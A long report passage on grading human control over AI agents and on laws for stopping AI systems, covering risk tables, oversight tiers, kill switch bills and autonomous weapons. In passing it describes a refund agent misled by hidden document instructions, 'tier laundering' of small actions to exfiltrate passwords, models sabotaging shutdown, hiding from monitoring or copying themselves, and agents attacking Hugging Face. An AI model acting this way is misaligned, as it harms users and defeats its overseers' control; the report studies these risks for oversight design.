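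The Department of Defense warns that the table, which resembles a risk matrix, "is not an assessment of risk". Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail from the history of similar valves, but most software is specific to its application and has no such history. The table therefore sets the minimum work needed to find out how much the software contributes to the risk.

A team that skips the work has to record the resulting uncertainty as a high risk for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 and low for index 4. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. The future users' representative must also agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

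Poor control therefore leads to more scrutiny of the software rather than more supervisors. This fits the standard's ranking of safety measures, from most to least preferred: removing the hazard, changing the design, adding protective devices, adding warnings, and using procedures and training. Programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone when an accident could be critical or catastrophic.

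The code analysis is less useful for AI because much of an AI agent's behaviour comes from numbers its model learned in training, which engineers can't read like ordinary code. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) also notes that the military standard gives little guidance on which protective measures suit each level of risk, and suggests that military projects draw on the car industry's standard.

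### The car safety table

ISO 26262 adds a third factor, exposure, which is how often a car is in a situation where a particular fault would be dangerous. Brake failure matters whenever the car is moving, while a fault that matters only on black ice has lower exposure. Engineers rate severity from S1 to S3, exposure from E1 to E4 and controllability from C1 to C3, with higher numbers being worse. They then look up an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. "QM" means that ordinary quality management is enough. Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* gives the level for every combination:

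| Severity and controllability | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 with C1 | QM | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 with C2 | QM | QM | QM | A |
| S1 with C3 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S2 with C1 | QM | QM | QM | A |
| S2 with C2 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S2 with C3 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3 with C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S3 with C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3 with C3 | A | B | C | D |

A fault with the worst severity and the highest exposure gets a B if nearly every driver can handle it and a D if many drivers can't. The carmaker has to meet the stricter level even if the part is no more likely to fail.

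Adding the three class numbers gives every level in the grid. A total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, while lower totals give QM. A lower class in one factor can therefore offset a higher class in another. A potentially fatal fault that drivers can't control gets a D at the highest exposure but a B two exposure classes lower. A potentially fatal fault that drivers can easily control also gets a B at the highest exposure.

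Giving credit for low exposure makes sense for black ice, which is no more likely to appear when a car has faulty brakes. It is riskier for an AI agent that strangers can reach. A fraudster who learns that the payments agent accepts a certain kind of forged invoice can send one every day, so a situation that was rare during testing becomes common. Assessors should give little credit for low exposure when someone could create the dangerous situation on purpose.

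### Requirements that depend on evidence

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, applies the same approach to AI systems, but makes the requirements depend on how well an organisation has tested its controls. Srivastava, who also co-wrote the automation model discussed earlier, rates consequences from 1 to 4. A system whose consequences rate 3 or 4 goes into the top monitoring tier if any one of these is true:

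- its controls have no measured record of working;
- the evidence about it is out of date or inconclusive;
- people might detect a failure only after the harm has begun.

If nobody knows how long detection takes, the assessor has to assume it is too slow. A single weakness is enough to require stricter oversight, so good evidence can't make up for late detection. Systems with severe or irreversible consequences never drop below the second tier, however good their controls are.

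Each tier has a schedule, which Srivastava offers as an illustration for organisations to adjust:

| Tier | Automated checks | Human review | Retest of controls | Permission lasts at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strictest) | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |
| 2 | Daily | Monthly | Quarterly | 180 days |
| 3 | Weekly | Quarterly | Twice a year | 365 days |
| 4 | Monthly | Yearly | Yearly | 365 days |

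If the payment company gives all three of its agent's operations a consequence rating of 3, deleting records goes into the top tier because detection is too slow. Changing the routing also goes into the top tier unless the company has tested whether the partner bank really agrees to reversals. Releasing payments can go into the second tier if an independent party has confirmed the drill results.

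A weekly review can't prevent a deletion that becomes final in one minute. Srivastava's rules for granting permission provide the more important protection. Under these rules, an organisation may not fully deploy a system while a claim about a severe or irreversible harm remains unproven. It may run the system in a restricted form only if a control outside the AI model demonstrably prevents that harm. Limiting the system to a few customers isn't enough, since those customers could still suffer the same harm.

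Srivastava illustrates the rules with an invented refund agent. In 3 of 20 tests, instructions hidden in a document made the agent attempt a refund above its limit. In another test, a separate check on the company's server blocked all 25 attempts. With so few trials, the check's failure rate could still be almost 14%, above the 10% maximum the company had set beforehand, so the claim that the check works remained unproven. After the company added an independent authorisation service, reviewers from outside the team saw it block 60 attempts out of 60, which put the upper limit on its failure rate at 6%. Even then, the agent was allowed to handle only 5% of customer requests for 30 days, because nobody had evidence from real operation.

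Human review, too, counts only if the organisation has measured how well reviewers catch planted errors at a realistic workload, and if the reviewers can block or reverse the action. For severe or irreversible harms, a team's measurements of its own reviewers don't count.

Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested whether R-BED leads to better decisions, and that people could manipulate the ratings. An organisation can follow every rule and still approve an unsafe system if its tests were poor.

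### Requirements for individual actions

An agent may read a file, send an e-mail and transfer money within a minute, and these actions don't need the same oversight. Bahidika (2026), in *Agentic Accountability*, therefore assigns each kind of action to one of four tiers according to its stakes and how easily people can reverse it:

| Tier | Stakes and reversibility | Oversight | Example in finance |
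|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | Low stakes, reversible | Logs and occasional audits | Reading a balance |
| Notify | Medium stakes | Immediate notice and a chance to revoke | Paying a scheduled bill |
| Approve | High stakes or hard to reverse | A person approves first | A transfer above a set amount |
| Forbid | Catastrophic or irreversible | Banned, or several people must authorise it | Signing a contract with a trading partner |

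The Notify tier works only if people have time to revoke the action. A company should therefore check that an action has Level 1 control before putting it in this tier, and require approval if it doesn't.

Bahidika tried the idea on 177 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-misses. Of these, 121 fell into Auto, 9 into Notify, 6 into Approve and 41 into Forbid. Pairs of annotators agreed moderately to substantially, scoring 0.58 to 0.77 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

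The pilot is less informative about the scheme than it appears from these numbers. The incident records had no rating for reversibility, so Bahidika used autonomy instead, and measured severity by the harm that had happened. All 41 incidents with tangible harm went into Forbid, and every incident with negligible harm went into Auto. But a company has to choose a tier before it knows which actions will cause harm.

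Bahidika estimates that the scheme would most plausibly have prevented or reduced the harm in 26 of the 41 cases, where the AI had medium or high autonomy. The estimate assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out harmless actions that the same rules would have blocked. The other 15 cases had low autonomy, and the paper classifies them inconsistently, as Forbid in its scoring table but as Notify in its estimate of prevented harm.

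Bahidika's warning about "tier laundering" doesn't depend on the pilot. An agent can combine several low-tier actions into something that belongs in a higher tier. It might read a file of passwords, which needs no approval, and then send the contents to an outside address in 25 small messages, none of which looks serious. Checking each action separately would miss the theft.

A limit on the total can catch some of these cases. If the accountant has to approve transfers above $10,000, an agent could still send 200 payments of $900 and move $180,000 without approval. A daily budget of $20,000 would limit it to 22 of these payments a day. Bahidika also proposes software that checks recent sequences of actions against known patterns and applies the highest tier that any match indicates, but has not tested it.

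### Averaging the scores or taking the worst

*EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) rates a system's autonomy from 0 to 4 and its consequences from 1 to 4, then averages the two and rounds up. The resulting level, from 1 to 4, determines how intensively a company tests the system. Level 1 requires experts to grade at least 100 items, such as sentences or tasks. Level 2 adds repeated runs and checks that graders agree, and level 3 adds further repeats and a record of every step. Only level 4 includes deliberate attacks, independent validation and monitoring after launch.

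A system that only answers questions has an autonomy of 0, so even with the gravest consequences it gets a 2 and nobody is required to attack it. This could be a mistake if, for example, a pharmacist relies on its answers about doses. The person reading the answer may have plenty of time but no way to recognise a wrong answer.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* goes to the other extreme. It rates an agent on twelve dimensions and puts it in the top tier if any rating is "high", so low ratings can't offset a serious risk. But long-term memory counts as high on the memory dimension, which puts an assistant that remembers its user's meeting preferences in the same tier as an agent that trades shares. Using the worst rating works well only when every dimension can cause serious harm by itself.

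### A sample requirement table

The table below is an illustration, not a published standard. Its severity boundaries come from the military categories. Low severity means a loss below $100,000 and no injury that causes a missed workday. Catastrophic means a possible death or a loss of at least $10 million, and serious covers everything in between. The low column applies only to small effects that are hard to reverse, since other minor operations need no grade.

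| Level of control | Low severity | Serious | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: immediate | Log every action and check a sample each month | Keep a named person on duty and run stop drills every quarter | Have two people approve each action, or add an independent automatic stop |
| 2: delayed | Alert a named person and test the method of repair | Cap the harm possible before anyone responds, and run drills every month | Hold each action until someone approves it, or meet the Level 4 standard |
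| 3: constrained | Check a sample each month and keep a list of whom to contact | Cap the harm a stop can't prevent, include outside parties in drills, and test a substitute for the system | Remove the constraint, or meet the Level 4 standard |
| 4: none | Test before launch and check the results each month | Get independent tests, add automatic limits outside the agent, and renew permission every 90 days | Do not run without independent proof that failures are rare enough |

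At low severity, the requirements are light because the possible loss is small. With immediate control, a monthly sample is enough to show whether people are overlooking errors. Delayed control allows some harm to occur, so someone has to know about it and be able to repair it. If the repair depends on an outsider, as with a misdirected e-mail, the list of contacts saves time. When nobody can intervene, the system has to be tested before launch, and the monthly check shows whether the test results still hold.

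Serious harm justifies paying people to be ready. A Level 1 grade depends on a quick response, so the company needs someone who is on duty and practises. At Level 2, the company can calculate the cap. If 95% of responses arrive within 40 minutes and the agent can spend $1,000 a minute, the other 5% of faults could still cost more than $40,000, so a fixed spending limit is safer than relying on the response alone. The three measures at Level 3 each address one kind of constraint: a stop that is only partial, one that needs consent and one that does serious harm itself. Level 4 has no human response to practise, so the money goes into independent tests and automatic limits, and the company must repeat the tests because its permission lasts only a short time.

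The catastrophic column is much stricter. Level 1 allows one response in twenty to miss its time limit, which is too many if a late response could kill someone. When an action waits for approval, a slow response only delays it. Two approvers can catch each other's mistakes, but each may rely on the other to do so, so the company should test them as a pair. Where waiting is impossible, an automatic stop covers the late responses. Delayed control could prevent most of a $50 million loss and still leave a catastrophic one, and under constrained control, people may be unable to stop the part of an operation that could kill someone. Operations under either kind of control must therefore improve to Level 1 or meet the standard for operations that nobody can stop. Airbags meet that standard because their makers can show how rarely they misfire, but few AI agents have a comparable record.

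If a mistake in any of the payment company's operations could cost $3 million, all the operations belong in the serious column. Releasing payments needs someone on duty and quarterly drills. Changing the routing needs a cap, joint drills with the partner bank and another way to send payments. Deleting records needs independent tests and limits that the agent can't change. The company could instead keep the last copy of the records for 28 minutes, which would bring deletion up to Level 1 and replace the independent tests with drills.

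### Scores are not probabilities

A table reduces complicated facts to a few classes, so it can rank operations in the wrong order. Suppose a fault in one operation costs $9 million unless people intervene in time, and they fail to do so in a third of cases. The expected loss is $3 million per fault. A fault in another operation costs $1.2 million, and nobody can intervene. Both losses are critical in the military table, but the first operation gets an index of 2 and the second an index of 1, so the first gets less scrutiny even though its expected loss is two and a half times as large.

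Calculating with class numbers can add to the error, because a 4 isn't twice as bad as a 2, and the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. ISO 26262 partly avoids this problem because its controllability classes correspond to failure by up to 1% of people, up to 10% and more than 10%, so each step is roughly tenfold. Adding such steps is like adding logarithms, which multiplies the underlying quantities. Averaging autonomy with consequences can't be justified this way, since no fixed factor separates one level of autonomy from the next.

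One reply is to base tiers on the estimated probability and size of harm where the estimates are good enough, as Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford. They consider cybersecurity a promising field for this because it has established methods and many reported incidents. Where the uncertainty is too large, they recommend describing specific scenarios and assigning tiers according to how much of a scenario has come true.

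When nobody can estimate how often software fails, analysts can also assume that it always does. According to a presentation published by NDIA, the US defence industry's association, analysts typically do this in their calculations. The calculated risk then depends entirely on what happens after the failure. This may exaggerate the danger, but it prevents an optimistic guess about reliability from hiding weak control.

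### Companies may grade themselves leniently

A developer who wants fewer requirements can often argue for a better grade. In the military table, an estimated loss of $990,000 is marginal, but one of $1 million is critical. Synopsys' *What is ASIL* points out that the car classes depend on words like "usually", which one engineer might read as 60% of the time and another as 90%. Caputo and colleagues note that, without regulation, the companies building the most advanced AI decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

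Worked examples leave less room for this. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) gives carmakers a method and sample results for collision hazards in systems such as steering and brakes. An engineer who rates a steering fault two levels below the sample would have to explain why. Caputo and colleagues add that auditors and regulators can compare companies more easily when the companies share methods than when each defines its own tiers. No comparable collection of graded examples exists for AI agents.

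Severity is easier to check if assessors base it on what the agent can do. A company may claim that its payments agent could never lose more than $90,000, but if the agent has permission to send $5 million a day, the assessor should start from $5 million. Srivastava similarly judges consequences before crediting any control, and requires someone other than the system's owner and evaluators to approve it when harm could be severe or irreversible. The approver needs to be independent in practice, since a manager whose bonus depends on the launch has the same motive as the developer.

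### Strict requirements may produce nominal control

In the sample table, an operation that nobody can stop needs independent tests if the harm could be serious. A company could try to avoid this expense by hiring a clerk to approve every action, then claiming Level 1. This pretense saves more money as the requirements for weak control get stricter. If the clerk has nine seconds for each request, the company has met the requirement on paper without making anyone safer. Bahidika warns that people tend to approve requests by reflex when the requests come at a bad moment and without enough information.

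The best reply is to grade the operation as if the reviewers weren't there until tests show they catch errors. Ali and colleagues likewise treat the reviewers as part of the system, and measure the share of planted errors they catch and the share of faulty outputs they accept. Srivastava also measures how often reviewers reject correct actions, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error but make the agent useless.

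Establishing a 99% catch rate with such tests requires about 300 catches in a row. At one planted error a day, that would take more than a working year, and the agent's model might change several times in the meantime. A spending cap or a delay before deletion is usually quicker to test, since a technician can run 300 attempts against it in an afternoon. Companies should therefore use reviewers mainly for decisions that need judgement, and put fixed limits on the harm a missed error can do.

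## What laws and official policies require

Most laws on stopping AI systems specify who may order a stop or what the stop must achieve, but let the company that runs the system decide how quickly people must be able to stop it. The company can therefore comply with some of these laws even if its staff would act too late to prevent harm.

The table compares the main laws and policies. The last column gives the weakest level of control that would probably comply with each. This is an interpretation, because none of them uses the four-level ladder.

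| Instrument | Status | Time | Who can order a stop | Effect | Weakest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | During use, with no deadline | The person assigned to oversee the system | A halt in a safe state | 2 |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Law, in force | When harm to life or body is imminent | The head of any central government agency | Emergency shutdown | None set in advance |
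| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Law, in force | After a serious incident | The developer, the provider or a state agency | Repair, suspension or recall | 2 |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Voluntary guidance | Before a high-stakes or irreversible action | A human approver | The action waits | 1 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | Bill | As soon as practicable after an order | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Anything from slowing a model to shutting it down | 2 |
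| AI Emergency Button Act (US Senate) | Bill | When the company decides | The company | Shutdown | 3 |
| California's recommendations of November 2026 | Proposal | Immediately, even during a court challenge | The state, if the developer fails to act | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat | 2 |
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Military policy | Depends on the weapon | Commanders and operators | "Appropriate" human judgement | 4, usually after senior review |

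### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for choosing job applicants, assessing people's credit and running critical infrastructure. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

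The Act sets no time limit and does not define a safe state, which generally means a condition in which a system can be left without causing further serious harm. It requires oversight that aims to prevent or minimise risks. Only Level 1 reliably prevents harm, but a provider could argue that Level 2 minimises it. One form of Level 3, a stop that itself does serious harm, would probably not leave the system in a safe state. Level 4 would be hard to defend, because a button that works only after the outcome is final does not make oversight effective.

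Oversight must also be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. A slow procedure may be enough for software that ranks job applicants over two weeks. If a machine can injure someone in half a second, a regulator might cite proportionality to demand a faster stop because the risk is so serious. The provider might also cite it, arguing that nobody could press a stop button in time and offering automatic limits instead.

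The Act comes closest to requiring Level 1 for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face from a street camera. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. They can take as long as they need, but they could still approve a false match without checking it.

The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses a high-risk system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also suspend the system if it has reason to think the system may create a risk even when used as instructed. Perez points out that the provider writes the instructions and that the Act gives deployers no independent way to discover such risks. A bank might therefore use faulty credit software for months because it does not know about the fault, even though it has the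 authority to switch the software off.

Public authorities have much slower powers. A national regulator can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and the company then has up to 15 working days to comply. Such an order could limit a harm that builds up over months, such as biased hiring, but not a fault that does all its damage within hours. Authorities may not use the stop button themselves. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, to restrict or withdraw it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

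Responsibility can also pass to a company that cannot stop the system. A retailer that puts its own name on a high-risk system becomes its provider, even though the original developer may still run the model. According to Perez, the developer then owes the retailer only cooperation, information and reasonable technical access, which the Act requires to support certification, not to let the retailer stop the system.

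The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. Most systems that private companies already use by then will remain exempt until their design changes significantly.

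The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still drafting the one on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, when the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, regulators presume that a provider who follows it complies with the matching part of the Act. Without a recognised standard, each provider has to choose a response time and justify it. Measurements from unannounced drills would be good evidence for that choice.

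The Act's high-risk category doesn't replace a company's own list of consequential operations. An agent that pays a company's suppliers probably falls outside the category, even though it could lose millions in an afternoon. The category usually does include software that screens job applicants, even if a manager reads every rejection before it goes out.

### Korea, Vietnam, China and Singapore

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown of a running system if harm to someone's life or body is imminent. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The aim is Level 1, since the harm hasn't happened yet. But the science minister can only recommend that developers build a shutdown function, so an operator might receive a valid request and have no way to carry it out. Perez also doubts that the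 power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no institution is dedicated to using it.

Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, requires human oversight of high-impact AI but adds no power to stop a running system. The science minister can order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. The Act also funds research into how to carry out the older law's emergency shutdown, which suggests the practical details have not yet been worked out.

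Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, divides the responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also demand a suspension. Level 2 would comply, because the duty begins only once something has gone wrong. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, the authorities can request a suspension even before an incident, during a transition period of 12 to 18 months, if they determine that the system risks causing serious harm.

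China's rules are mainly about controlling information. Measures from 2023 require a generative AI provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct the problem or if the case is serious. When they must first order a correction and wait for the provider to refuse, their control is delayed at best. Measures on human-like chatbots, in effect since July 2026, require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service.

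Singapore has no binding AI statute, but its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises companies to limit in advance what an agent can access and to require human approval at checkpoints, such as before a payment or a permanent deletion. It also advises them to check that the approvers remain effective, since people tend to trust a system that has worked well so far. If approvers have enough time and information, this amounts to Level 1. The advice would suit a payments agent well.

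### Bills in the US Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company that runs them earns at least $500 million a year from them. The company would have to be able to shut a model down completely, and also to stop it from processing new requests, block suspicious accounts, reduce its computing power or disable individual capabilities.

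The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour by an AI system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. They also include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring software or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

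After receiving an order, the company would have to act "as soon as practicable" and confirm that it had done so. According to Perez, it could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports that disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

Level 2 would generally satisfy these rules. An order issued after ten people have died can only limit further harm, but one issued after a system has sabotaged its shutdown might come before the system hurts anyone. Even then, the secretary must first learn of the sabotage, consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and make a determination, which all takes time.

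The bill also covers cases where stopping an AI system would itself cause harm. Officials might hesitate to shut down a model that hospitals rely on, so they could start by disabling one capability. They could also require the company to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. If that works, it removes one of the constraints that put an operation at Level 3.

The bill may not cover the kind of system that prompted it. According to Anadolu Agency, it applies only to companies that offer the system to outside users and earn revenue from it, but the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing. Whether the bill covers such models might depend on how broadly regulators define the system.

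Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason it was "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The July attack supports his view. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only afterwards, so federal officials wouldn't have known during the attack which company to order to act. But a company required to build these controls can also use them without an order. Thierer also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety, which is possible but hard to test before such a law exists.

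The bill had not become law by early October, when Perez published his article. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States but let companies decide when to use it. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy tried to advance the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September and Senator Rand Paul blocked him. The bill could still advance through the regular process, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected none of the three AI proposals then before them to advance.

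As Kennedy describes the bill, any working switch would satisfy it, even one that cuts off a service people depend on, so Level 3 might comply. Paul asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions. A switch would add little if a pharmacist reads the software's advice before dispensing a drug, because the pharmacist can already ignore that advice. It would matter more if the software could release the drug by itself.

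The US government has already forced a company to withdraw AI models without any such law. In June 2026, it used export controls against two Anthropic models. The company had 90 minutes to take one of them down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. But the government disclosed no specific security finding, and Anthropic argued that such a power should rest on a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts.

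### California's emergency shutdown proposal

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order that gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) explains. News reports associated the order with a kill switch, but it did not require companies to install one. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly.

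UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a report that recommends letting the state halt a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control. A developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger has passed.

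CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would use this power only if the company failed to contain the problem itself. This makes sense because the developer knows the system best and has the means to stop it, but it also delays the state's response. For example, if officials give a developer four hours to contain a fault, only the developer can prevent harm that becomes irreversible within three hours.

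The proposal seems stricter about evidence than the bills in Congress. Companies would have to plan with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Independent testers would check regularly that models can't resist a shutdown or copy parts of themselves to other servers. Models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to the report. The developer may have only Level 3 or 4 control over those copies, however well its own switch works.

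Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and within 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent. Officials can't order a stop until they know about a problem, so a 15-day delay under the current deadline could outweigh any time the state saves by issuing orders faster.

None of this had become law by early December 2026. Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom wanted legislators to act before he left office. Four legislators had drafted bills, and Newsom planned another executive order so that state agencies could prepare before any of the bills passed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). Such an order can speed up preparation, but only the legislature can create the shutdown power. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra,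 has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

### Autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service, which advises US legislators, says in its *Defense Primer* on the policy that this can mean human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and that it doesn't require manual control. A commander who makes those decisions and then launches a weapon that nobody can recall may therefore comply with the directive while operating at Level 4.

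The directive requires such weapons to complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If they cannot, they must break off the attack or ask the operator for further instructions. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

Weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases from sudden or massed attacks don't need this senior approval, provided that an operator supervises them and that they target objects, such as missiles, rather than people. Supervising means being able to end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage" occur. Level 2 would meet this definition, since the definition allows some damage. But an operator defending a ship from a missile may have only seconds, which makes even Level 2 difficult to achieve.

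In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado aircraft as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The battery's crew could have held fire, but according to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, they had about a minute to decide, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. A rule that puts a person in charge of firing doesn't ensure that the person has the time or knowledge to recognise a mistake.

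The United Nations talks, which the states extended by two years in November 2026, have not yet produced a rule that could prevent such cases. Because the states decide by consensus, a single government can block an agreement. The states still disagree about when people must exercise control. If people only have to choose the target area and duration in advance, a Level 4 weapon could comply with a future treaty. If they must be able to call off an attack, the treaty would require at least Level 2.

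### What forty instruments leave out

Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI, from statutes to company policies, and found binding requirements on stopping AI systems in only seven. These are the EU AI Act, Korea's two framework acts, Vietnam's law, two sets of Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act. He counted any provision that lets a public authority order a halt, obliges a company to carry one out or requires a built-in way to stop the system.

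Of the seven, only the EU Act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law deal with stopping a system while it is running. The others cover stopping a service or someone's use of it. Under California's act, for example, a company has 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the system's ability to disclose that its output comes from AI, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

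The figure of seven in forty understates how much the law requires. Thirteen of the forty are similar state laws on companion chatbots, and another twelve are international texts, technical standards and corporate policies, most of which have no legal force. Seven of the remaining fifteen contain a binding requirement. Perez also excludes laws for particular activities, such as vehicle codes, even though a Texas official can use one to suspend a self-driving car's authorisation.

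His findings about what the requirements omit don't depend on this count. An AI agent can be stopped at several points, and Perez identifies six:

- the model;
- the agent's connections to tools and other services;
- the server that runs the agent's program;
- the servers that run the model;
- the processors;
- the power supply.

Different companies may control the points at which an AI system can be stopped, and stopping it at one point may not stop all of it. If a developer cuts off a payments agent's access to its model, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the payment company shuts down the program, a payment already on its way to the bank continues. No law or official policy specifies the order in which to stop the parts or requires anyone to confirm that the whole system has stopped. The EU AI Act sets an order only for companies to notify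 one another.

Cutting the power may destroy the logs that investigators need, but among these instruments only the Chinese measures on human-like chatbots require a provider to store the relevant records. No instrument in force specifies who may restart a system or on what evidence. Anthropic restored access to its models in stages, after training a filter that blocked the known way around their safeguards, but no statute required it to do so. California's recommendations, published after the survey, would at least require officials to lift a shutdown order once the danger has passed.

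Perez also objects that companies usually judge for themselves whether a problem is serious enough to require a stop. Anyone on an escalator may press the stop button, but under most AI laws the relevant information comes from the company that built the system. A bank that discovers a fault can suspend its own use of the system and alert others, but it has no say in whether other banks keep using it.

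Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published policies that set out when they would delay or withhold the development or release of a dangerous model. According to Perez, none of the three companies commits to being able to stop a model that is already running. A company can therefore follow its policy exactly and still have Level 4 control over a released model.

Perez proposes an emergency law that would let a government agency order cloud companies and others who control the infrastructure to interrupt specific AI activity. Each order would state its reasons and the conditions for restarting, and would expire soon unless renewed. All the companies involved would agree on a shutdown plan before deployment. Their systems would also have to verify every stop command so that an attacker could not shut down a service by impersonating the agency.

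Voluntary cooperation can work too. When the Conficker worm spread across the internet from 2008, security companies, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it. But a participant later recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything", since members could quit. A legal duty to cooperate would solve that problem, but it wouldn't give anyone a working way to stop a system. In the incidents Perez studied that involved highly autonomous systems, people usually lacked the technical means to stop the system, not the authority.

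### The dispute over mandated human oversight

Critics argue that a law requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. They defer to the algorithm when it is wrong, or overrule it when it is right. The requirement then falsely reassures the public and helps governments justify algorithms they perhaps shouldn't use at all. It also lets agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the staff supposedly in control.

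The experiments on automation bias support Green's premise, since wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists. Green would therefore require an agency to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow it.

Defenders reply that a person does more than catch errors. An official can explain a decision to the person it affects or refuse to carry it out, and has to answer for it. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and he correctly reported a false alarm. Nobody had programmed that judgement into the system. The Patriot crew could have distrusted their system too, but they fired. Two cases can't show how often people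 refuse when they should.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) suggests that lawmakers first decide what they want the person in the loop to do. Someone who explains why a bank refused a loan needs to understand the decision and have time to talk, while someone who stops misdirected payments has to act before they settle. A person who can't change an outcome might still treat a customer with respect, but a law that requires a person for that reason shouldn't count as protection against a harmful outcome.

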